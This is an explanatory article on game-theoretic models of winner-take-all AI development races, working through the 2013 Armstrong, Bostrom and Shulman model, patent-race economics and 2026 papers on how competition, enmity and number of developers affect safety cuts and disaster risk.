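# Winner-take-all race models of AI catastrophe

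## What is a winner-take-all AI race?

A winner-take-all AI race is a contest in which several developers try to be first to build a very powerful AI system, and the winner gets all or most of the reward. Each developer in such a race can move faster by taking less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote an early and much-cited model of this contest in 2013. Economists and AI researchers have since used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out how likely such a race is to end in catastrophe and what would make it safer.

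In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. One obstacle, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, is that each firm may think that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

### Two developers and one test

Suppose developer A is one month ahead of developer B. Whoever releases a system first collects a prize worth 100 units, and the other gets nothing. A safety test takes three months and catches every dangerous fault. A system released without the test has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, which would leave both developers with nothing. If A tests and B doesn't, A finishes two months after B and loses the prize.

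The average payoffs look like this (80 is a four-in-five chance of 100):

| | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 100, B gets 0 | A gets 0, B gets 80 |
| **A skips the test** | A gets 80, B gets 0 | A gets 80, B gets 0 |

A would like both to test, because it would then win the whole 100 safely. But B would then be sure to lose, and it has a chance at the prize only if it skips. A can predict that B will skip, so A skips too and settles for 80.

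Both developers skipping the test is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A would drop from 80 to 0 if it alone tested, and B would come second whether or not it tested. Both testing is not an equilibrium, since B could go from 0 to 80 by skipping the test. In the equilibrium, A does worse than if both tested, B does no better, and everyone else faces a 20 percent chance of a disaster that three months of testing would have prevented. The disaster risk is the probability, in equilibrium, that the race ends in disaster, which here is 20 percent.

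The reward in this case is a winner-take-all prize, meaning that all or most of it goes to whoever builds the decisive AI first. A patent is a familiar example. The three-month test represents the safety-performance trade-off, the assumption that precautions slow developers down, so cutting them improves the chance of winning. The disaster is shared because one developer causes it and it destroys everyone's payoff.

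The usual real-world candidate for a shared disaster is loss of control over the AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Two are familiar from earlier arms races: a rival might overtake the country that started the race, or the race might set off a war. The new danger is that people lose control of the AI, in which case it hardly matters which country built it.

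### Bostrom's race dynamic

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Bostrom argued that if several projects are close to success and the first to succeed stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised his model in *Superintelligence 28*. A team's performance depends on its capability (raw ability and luck) and on a penalty for the precautions it takes. In the simplest version, performance is capability minus the penalty, and the team with the highest performance wins. A team with a capability of 10 and a penalty of 3 therefore performs at 7, and loses to a team with a capability of 8 that takes no precautions.

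Teams in a race still have a reason to take precautions, because the winner has to live in the world it wins. Grace noticed that if precautions had only drawbacks, no team would ever take them, even without a rival. A team that neglects safety entirely may be racing towards a worthless prize, and would often prefer a smaller chance of a more valuable one. So in many models a race leads to less safety than the teams would want, rather than none at all. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out a model of this kind. Grace also compared the situation to a tragedy of the commons, in which each person gains from neglect while doing a small harm to everyone, except that in a race one player takes the winnings.

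In a reply to the same post, the policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted the trade-off. He suggested that customers might reward careful firms, and that safety and capability might improve together if the field moved towards AI that works closely with people over long periods. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was useful mainly for probing assumptions and prompting richer models. His doubt seems strongest for everyday reliability, which customers can see and pay for. It is weaker for a precaution like A's test, which takes three months however much customers value the result.

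### Why the winner might take all

In most industries, the second firm to market can still make a profit. Bostrom thinks AI could be different because the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, gives his definition of this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination".

That is a high bar, and it depends on how capable the rest of the world is. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 but might no longer be enough today. Even the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945 is not a clear example, and readers of Grace's post disagreed about it. One thought the United States could have used its few bombs, and the ones that followed, to dominate the world. Another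 answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

The argument that AI could meet this threshold depends on the speed of takeoff, the rise of AI from roughly human level to vastly superhuman. A fast takeoff takes days to months, too little time for rivals to catch up or institutions to adapt, while a slow one takes years or decades. A fast takeoff could happen if AI systems do AI research, because better systems would produce better research, which would produce better systems. The first project to enter this loop would pull away from the second. Bostrom observed that in some historical cases the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. A three-month lead would be small in a ten-year takeoff, but it would let the leader finish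 a two-month takeoff before its rival started.

A rival can fall far behind even when the two takeoffs overlap. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months in his scenario, which is slower than a fast takeoff in the sense above. Gan took that figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an illustration. Progress accelerates, so the leader takes about 15 months to reach the halfway mark on Gan's capability index and about three more to finish. A competitor three months behind on the same path would be only halfway along when the leader finished.

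Whether that lead becomes permanent depends on more than speed. Bostrom's list of factors includes how easily ideas spread, whether governments regulate or seize the winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead once far enough ahead. The outcome is unipolar if one actor holds decisive power after the transition, such as a government whose AI could shut down every competing project. It is multipolar if several actors hold such power, such as a handful of companies and states running systems of similar strength. Grace pointed out that an extremely capable AI could still leave power divided, because different parties might control different copies of it. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) lists as an open question whether a global hegemon would emerge after a soft (slow) takeoff.

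Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a guest section for Grace's post, was sceptical that a small group could get so far ahead, because new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group will also usually sell or lease the technology, which is more useful at larger scale. Christiano thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. A reader objected that a would-be conqueror only has to overpower armies, not most of the economy. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

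The estimate depends on the size of the project. By the same arithmetic, a developer with 100 billion dollars would need only a hundred-fold jump. Christiano also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. The two differ mainly on how likely such a jump is.

If the winner of an AI race would gain a decisive advantage, states have reason both to race and to fear the race. A state that expects a rival to dominate it soon has a motive to attack before that happens. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) centres on this problem. It argues that the assumptions that might persuade the United States to race also imply a higher risk of great-power war, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive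 military advantage and that states put survival first.

### The economics of patent races

Economists were studying contests for a single prize more than thirty years before anyone modelled an AI race. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, a number of identical firms each invest a sum in research. The money buys a rate of discovery, *h*, the chance per unit of time of completing the invention. The firm that finishes earliest takes the whole prize, and the chance that firm *i* is the one to do so is its share of the total rate:

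$$\frac{h_i}{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n}$$

With three equal firms, each has one chance in three of winning. If all three double their rates, their chances stay the same and the extra money only makes the innovation arrive sooner. Each firm ignores how its own effort reduces the others' chances, so together they invest more than would be best for them jointly. Loury also found that too many firms enter. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society, and that the market may produce "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking". Models of AI races also predict excessive speed, but they predict too much risk-taking rather than too little.

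In Loury's model, firms can't get ahead of one another during the race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied what happens when they can. Suppose two firms each become more likely to make a discovery as they gain experience. Research would be profitable for either firm alone, but both would lose money if they competed to the end. The firm that starts slightly earlier will be the first to reach the level of experience at which staying in the race is profitable even against a rival, and from then on it won't quit. The second firm foresees this and drops out at once. Any head start is enough, however small, so the economists called the result ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

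The result no longer holds if the follower can jump ahead. This can happen when research comes in stages and the follower completes one first by luck, or when the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay, which gives the follower time to catch up unnoticed. Fudenberg and colleagues found that preemption returns as the delay shrinks to zero. In the main model of Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the pattern is less abrupt. The leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap between them narrows.

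In these patent races, the loser has wasted its money, but the public still gets the invention, though getting it sooner may not have been worth the effort. In AI race models, one racer's haste can ruin everyone. Fudenberg and Koh say this distinguishes their model from earlier ones, because research creates a common hazard and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Gan calls the resulting distortion the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning, but with three identical labs it takes into account only a third of the danger it adds. A developer that quits an AI race can also still lose everything through the carelessness of those who stay in, whereas a firm that quits a patent race loses only what it has already spent.

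### Prize, capability gap and information

The skipped test in the case of A and B follows from three assumptions, and changing any one of them can change the result.

The prize went entirely to the winner. Suppose instead that the runner-up in a race without a disaster keeps 90 out of 100. If A tests, B now gets 90 by testing as well and an average of 80 by skipping, so both testing becomes an equilibrium. (Both skipping remains one too, and each developer would still have to trust the other.)

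The capability gap, which is the leader's capability minus the second team's, gave A a lead of only one month. If A led by four months, it could run the three-month test, finish first whatever B did, and collect the full 100.

The example assumed that A knew exactly how far ahead it was, and this affects its choice. Suppose instead that A knows only that it is ahead, and expects B to skip testing. A then does better by testing only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its lead will outlast the test. If A were four months ahead but only 70 percent sure that its lead was long enough, it would skip a test it had time to run.

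## Why would a rational developer cut safety to come first?

Developer A could only run its three-month test or skip it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety, so its model can show how far a rational team would cut safety.

### The model

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). As in Bostrom's simplest version, the team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose *s* = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

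A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. The variable *e* is enmity, which measures how much a team loses when a rival succeeds. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The worked numbers for this model all use *e* = 1, the highest enmity it covers.

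The number μ, the importance of capability, sets how much skill and luck count compared with caution, because safety always runs from 0 to 1. If μ is 10, a fully careful team gains one point by dropping every precaution, while capabilities can differ by up to ten points. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops every precaution will beat any fully careful rival, however capable.

### Where the cutting stops

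In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it. Because the teams are in identical positions when they choose, the relevant equilibrium is one in which they all pick the same safety level *s*. Each of the *n* teams then wins with probability 1/*n*. Teams that know their own capability, or everyone's, behave differently.

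Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. Wherever the best rival's capability happens to lie, the chance that the team's own capability lies just below it, within ε, is ε/μ. If the team wins, its expected payoff is *s*. If the rival wins, it is *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the cut gains the team

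$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{se}{\mu}$$

The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now wins with a more dangerous AI. That costs it ε/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en} \quad \text{if } \mu < en, \qquad s = 1 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

The disaster risk is 1 − *s*.

If two teams start at full safety (*s* = 1), with μ and *e* both equal to 1, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 and loses 0.005, so it cuts. Its rival cuts for the same reason. As both become less careful, winning is worth less because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. When both reach *s* = 0.5, a further cut of 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005, so they stop there, with a 50 percent risk of disaster.

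Neither team has gained anything by this. Each had an even chance of winning at the start, and each still has one. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same model to study a profit-sharing scheme, gives a team's average payoff as

$$(1 - \text{disaster risk}) \times \left[\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}(1-e)\right]$$

For our two teams, this falls from 0.5 at full safety to 0.25 in equilibrium. Both would prefer to return to full safety, but a team that did so alone would lose more by winning the race less often than it would gain from the extra safety.

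The formula gives these results for other races at *e* = 1:

| Teams (*n*) | Importance of capability (μ) | Safety (*s*) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The parameter μ measures how much capability matters. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 brings the teams' capabilities closer together, so a small cut in safety is twice as likely to change who wins. The teams keep cutting safety until the prize is worth half as much to them as before. If μ is close to 0, they take almost no precautions.

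Going from two teams to five strengthens the incentive to cut safety because each team's own cut becomes less likely to cause a disaster. The chance that a small cut changes who wins is still ε/μ, however many rivals there are. But a team in a field of five wins only one time in five, and when it loses, the risk of disaster depends on the winner's safety instead of its own.

Armstrong and colleagues thought there was little anyone could do about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, although funders could favour approaches in which taking risks gives little advantage. They suggested reducing the number of teams by encouraging groups to merge.

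### The number of racers

Adding a team to this model also adds talent, because the best of five random capabilities is usually higher than the best of two. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask what happens if the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among a different number of firms. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of coming first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

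If an industry's 1,000 researchers all work for one firm, that firm has no rival to beat and can put many of them on safety. If five firms employ 200 each, every firm has a reason to move people from safety to speed, so more of the 1,000 end up working on speed. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that splitting an industry this way makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more likely to end in doom when it arrives.

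They also find that each firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that staying out doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe, so it may as well join and hope to win. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whatever one firm does, and the firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 100 from a safe win. If the firm stays out, it expects to lose 40. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, it expects to lose only 28, so joining is better, even though the firm would prefer that nobody raced.

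More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also raise the risk of doom when the number of firms exceeds the same cutoff. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because a firm that expects to gain from AGI will spend some of them on safety so that it survives to benefit. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

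Gan also finds that more labs mean more danger, in a model where each lab has its own computing power and a new lab takes none from the others. He assumes a 75 percent risk of disaster with three racing labs, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's example. With two labs the risk is then 53 percent, and with four or five it is 81 percent. Because the 75 percent is an assumption, the differences between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves. The calculation also assumes that, for a given speed of research, the industry's total hazard stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, up to five labs.

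Polborn (2025) reached the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, written before his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. He found that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes all of them more careful.

Polborn's model drops the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the first AI ends the contest and the other teams stop work. In Polborn's, every player finishes a version of the technology and then competes with it. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own version. A looser version is stronger, but any version looser than some unknown threshold destroys everyone, so the risk depends only on the most reckless player. A more careful player can loosen its restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. All the players therefore end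 up equally reckless, at a level set by whoever wants most to win.

Polborn works through an example in which the risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. Let *v* be the value of winning compared with the loss from a disaster, and let *m* be decisiveness, which is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. The disaster risk in the safest equilibrium is

$$\left[1 + \frac{n^2}{n-1} \cdot \frac{1 + v/n}{mv}\right]^{-1}$$

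unless the technology's maximum risk is lower than this. Take players for whom winning is worth only a tenth of what a disaster would cost. If *m* is 3, a player with a 10 percent stronger technology has odds of about 4 to 3 against a single rival. The disaster risk is then 7 percent with two players and 3 percent with ten. If *m* is 30, the same advantage gives odds of about 17 to 1, and the risk is 42 percent with two players and 21 percent with ten. (There is always a worse equilibrium too, in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because a player who is careful alone loses the contest and prevents nothing.)

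More players make Polborn's contest safer for two reasons. First, a small improvement raises a player's chance of winning by less when there are many rivals, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it raises it by the same amount however many there are. Second, a player whose recklessness causes a disaster suffers it whoever would have won, so the harm to that player doesn't shrink as the field grows. Both reasons are necessary. If only the winner's safety mattered in Polborn's contest, extra players would make the race more dangerous. If the least careful team set the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams would still increase the danger. Polborn's result also requires that players fear a disaster at least as much as they want to win, so it doesn't cover teams with an enmity of 1, for whom losing is already as bad as a disaster.

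The case for mergers is therefore weaker than it looks in the 2013 model. It is strongest if the first AI ends the race, or if each lab adds a separate danger, as in Gan's model. It is weakest if all the developers release similar systems and any one of them could cause the disaster.

### What safety costs

Rendall and colleagues treat the trade-off between safety and performance as a fact. They think a race could push officials to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. But they don't measure how much safety work slows development, and the size of that slowdown makes a large difference to whether cutting safety is rational.

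In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit. The choice of one is harmless in itself, because changing μ has the same effect as changing this exchange rate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets μ this way, noting that when μ is high, a firm gives up a smaller part of its score to reach a given level of safety. Halving the performance lost per unit of safety would have the same effect as doubling μ, and two teams that would have run a 50 percent risk would then choose full safety.

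A more important assumption is that every unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. Some precautions probably slow a team down very little and others a great deal. Suppose the first 90 percent of safety reduces performance by a tenth as much per unit as in the original model, and the last 10 percent by twice as much. Two teams with μ and *e* equal to 1 would keep all of the first 90 percent, because dropping it would hardly improve their chances of winning, and would drop all of the last 10 percent. The disaster risk would be 10 percent instead of 50. This race would look responsible from outside because the teams would take most of the usual precautions and skip only the ones that slow them down most.

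Some safety work may improve performance, as Brundage suggested in his reply to Grace. An AI that follows instructions more reliably is less likely to do harm and more useful, including to its developer's own researchers. Suppose precautions up to *s* = 0.7 raise a team's score and only those beyond it lower the score. No team would then go below 0.7, because doing so would make it both slower and less safe. The disaster risk would be 30 percent with either two teams or five. Competition would push teams up to 0.7 as strongly as it discouraged them from going higher. The model would still apply as before to the remaining risk, which only precautions that slow a team down can remove.

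In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by speeding up. The 2013 model leaves out this effect because its teams don't choose how fast to go separately from how careful to be. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept to their old pace, the disaster risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements he tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain in safety.

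Gan also tested a rule requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5. The labs put all the rest into capability research, and the risk fell to about 54 percent. The rule helps, but it doesn't reduce what each lab stands to gain from being first.

### When full safety isn't available

A team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can always remove the risk by choosing *s* = 1, but real developers may not know how to. Suppose the best known precautions still leave a 20 percent chance of disaster. In the race between two teams with μ = 2, the risk is then 20 percent instead of zero. With μ = 1 it stays at 50 percent, because the teams were already choosing less safety than those precautions would provide. A zero in the table above therefore means only that the race adds no danger beyond what would remain without it. In Gan's model, even labs that agree on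 the best common pace run a 6 percent risk.

In the model, the teams also know exactly how much safety they are choosing. Polborn questions this using the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go ahead if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn calls that kind of precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right model. Their model was wrong in a later hydrogen bomb test, where the explosion was two and a half times as large as they had calculated because they had overlooked how one form of lithium in the fuel would behave.

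An AI developer could overrate its safety precautions, and a race makes it more likely that the winner has done so. A team that makes this mistake will think it can manage with fewer precautions. It will then be faster than an equally capable team that judges the danger correctly, so it will win more often.

### Choosing more than once

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team sets its safety level once, before anyone knows who is ahead, whereas real developers can change theirs every time a rival releases something. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in practice teams might reach the equilibrium in small steps, each cutting safety a little in response to the others, but they calculate only the equilibrium itself.

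*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game that allows for this, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe round moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe round by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end takes the prize. Each unsafe round raises the chance that the company will have a setback and lose everything it has earned, including the prize.

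In a game like this, a company that falls behind has a particular reason to take risks. If it is 1 behind a rival that plays safe, it needs two unsafe rounds to draw level, and after the fifth round it can't be sure of getting them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind leaned more towards unsafe development, and it attributes participants' choices to competition as well as to their taste for risk. Participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice.

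The 2013 model can't produce this behaviour when no team knows its own capability, because then no team knows it is behind. With repeated choices, the danger could be lower than the model predicts, because a team that sees its rival being careful may stay careful too. It could also be higher, because some team is nearly always behind. The participants played an idealised game, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about AI companies, but its direction is plausible for them too. The rules in *Humans Are More Diverse* also protect careful players more than a real disaster would. A setback in the game hits only the company that took the risks, so a company can protect its earnings by playing safe. In a shared disaster, a careful company could still lose everything because of its rival's choices.

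## How does the size of the prize change the danger?

Armstrong and colleagues set enmity at 1 in their model's worked examples, so a team lost as much when a rival won safely as it did in a disaster. Real developers might lose less when a rival wins safely. A company that comes second may still sell its own systems, and its staff and owners would still live in a world with a safe AI.

With two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capability, lower enmity has this effect:

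| Enmity (*e*) | Safety (*s*) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

The risk reaches zero while the teams still care a good deal about who wins. A team at full safety that cuts safety by 0.01 still loses 0.005, but its gain shrinks in proportion to enmity, from 0.01 at *e* = 1 to 0.005 at *e* = 0.5. At that point the gain only equals the loss, so the team has no reason to cut.

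In a race among *n* teams, teams start cutting safety only when enmity, *e*, is greater than μ/*n*. With five teams and μ = 1, that limit is 0.2, and an enmity of 0.5 produces a 60 percent risk. Lowering enmity enough to make a two-team race safe can therefore still leave a larger field in serious danger.

Enmity isn't the same as the size of the prize. It is the part of the winner's advantage over a disaster that a team loses by coming second:

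$$e = \frac{\text{value of winning} - \text{value of losing safely}}{\text{value of winning} - \text{value of a disaster}}$$

In this model, a larger prize adds no danger if the runner-up's reward grows in proportion. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a company, losing safely is worth 50 and a disaster is worth 0. Enmity is then 0.5. If the rewards for winning and losing safely both double, enmity is still 0.5 and the companies behave as before. If only the winner's reward doubles, enmity rises to 0.75 and the disaster risk goes from zero to 33 percent.

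By the same formula, teams in this model are more careful when a disaster would be worse for them. Suppose the winner gets 100 and a loser gets 0. If a disaster also leaves every team with 0, enmity is 1 and the risk is 50 percent. If a disaster leaves every team with −100, enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Some of these give the loser more, and others make it mind less who won. The difference matters for states, because a government that fears a rival's values may not care much about a share of the rival's profits. It might even prefer a disaster to the rival's victory. Its enmity would then be above 1, which the model doesn't cover.

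### The suicide region

Tan (2026), by contrast, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in a race already under way, the harm from a disaster, however large, has no effect on when a player deploys its AI.

His model has two players who could each deploy. Whoever goes first pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the AI is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *f*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

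$$\text{Leader: } (1-f)pV - (1-p)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower: } fpV - (1-p)D$$

A player wants to go first if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, is in both payoffs, so it cancels out of the comparison. A player then prefers to lead whenever

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2f)p}$$

Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Deploying it costs 10. If it is safe, the leader gains 100 and the follower gets nothing. In a catastrophe, each player loses 500. The leader expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and the follower expects −100. Each player would therefore rather deploy than let the other do it, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed.

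Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", which runs from 12.5 to 137.5 in this example. If the AI is worth less than 12.5, getting ahead doesn't justify deploying it. If it is worth more than 137.5, deploying is worthwhile even without a rival.

If each player instead loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200, so going first is still better by 70. The range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss still starts at 12.5, but its top rises to 262.5. The worse catastrophe therefore widens this range without deterring anyone.

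The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how much danger a hasty player adds. In the 2013 model, a team that cuts safety to win replaces a rival's AI with a more dangerous one. In Tan's comparison, the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever deploys, so a player that goes first takes the prize from its rival without adding to the risk both would have faced anyway.

### When the cost of catastrophe matters again

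The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at once and with the same risk. Tan gives a nuclear standoff as a case where this fails. A state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, because the threat of retaliation keeps the other side from striking. Waiting is then worth about 0 instead of carrying the same expected loss as attacking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

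The same thing happens with AI if waiting would prevent deployment altogether. In the example, a player would compare −30 with 0 and wait.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. Suppose a player is unsure whether its rival will deploy. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500, a player that waits loses 100 if the rival deploys and nothing if it doesn't, while a player that deploys loses 30 either way. The player should therefore deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 30 percent likely to do so. This threshold is 65 percent for a catastrophic loss of 1,000 and 93 percent for a loss of 5,000. A larger catastrophe does deter a player, unless the player is certain that its restraint would make no difference.

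A delay can also matter when it doesn't prevent deployment. Tan assumes that more time for safety research makes an AI more likely to be safe. Suppose that if one player waits, its rival will deploy later, when the chance of safety has risen from 80 to 90 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500, the player expects to lose 50 by waiting and 30 by deploying now, so it deploys. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, the player expects to lose 100 by waiting and 130 by deploying now, so it waits.

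This helps to explain a disagreement that Tan discusses. In 2025, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND modelled the race as a choice between cooperating and defecting. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race starts, while his are already in it. But a rival's deployment can still be uncertain once a race is under way, and the cancellation happens only if deployment is certain. Timing seems to matter mainly because rivals become harder to stop as they get closer to deployment.

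The prospect of catastrophe can also speed up the race. Suppose a player thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 percent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 500, the player expects to lose 200 if the rival goes first but only 30 if it goes first itself. The advantage of leading grows from 70 to 170, and it would grow further if the catastrophe were worse. Tan calls the extra 100 the "saviour premium". He sees this kind of reasoning in Elon Musk's stated purpose for founding the AI company xAI, which was to counter what Musk saw as misaligned competitors.

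If two developers each believe they are the safer one, both will hurry, even though at most one of them can be right. A developer that trusts its rival more than itself has the opposite incentive. If it thinks the rival's AI is 95 percent likely to be safe, it loses only 25 by letting the rival go first, compared with 30 by deploying its own, so it would rather wait.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would do little to slow the race. It would convince players that a catastrophe could be worse than they had thought, but the cost of a catastrophe cancels out of their decision. The prediction seems too strong if the disaster also frightened the rival. In the example above, a player that now thought its rival was only 20 percent likely to deploy would wait, even if its estimate of the damage hadn't changed.

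### The contest in Gan's model

In Gan's model, a lab that speeds up adds to the danger, so the danger doesn't cancel out. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research, while the share for safety research is fixed at 5 percent. A faster lab finishes sooner, so it has less time to learn how to make AI safe.

Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over the months. A total hazard of *H* means a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−*H*), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. A month's delay that saves "1 percent" lowers this total by 0.01, which raises the chance of survival by about 1 percent of its current value.

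A lab stops speeding up at the point where a month's delay by every lab would lower the total hazard by

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

The symbols mean the following:

- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, which is how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later.
- κ (kappa) is the sensitivity of the contest to a head start. It is decisiveness measured in time. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by exp(κ).
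- π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. It has nothing to do with the number 3.14.

In the baseline there are three labs, *r* is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth 1 unit and the winner gets a prize worth 3 more, so the contest decides who gets three of the industry's six units. In the 2013 model's terms, the winner has 4 and a loser has 1, so enmity is 0.75.

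If the three labs are level and one gets a month ahead, its chance of winning rises from 33 to about 35 percent. This is worth about 0.05 units, or 2.5 percent of the 2 units it expects to have if there is no catastrophe. Getting its payoff a month sooner adds another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.

A lab that gives up this gain by delaying a month on its own removes only a third of the hazard that the same delay by all three would remove. So the delay is worthwhile for the lab only if a month's delay by everyone would save at least three times 2.75 percent. The formula splits this total into three parts:

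- Discounting contributes 0.25 percent.
- The hazard externality contributes 0.5 percent.
- The contest for the prize contributes 2 × 0.075 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent.

Together they come to about 8.3 percent a month.

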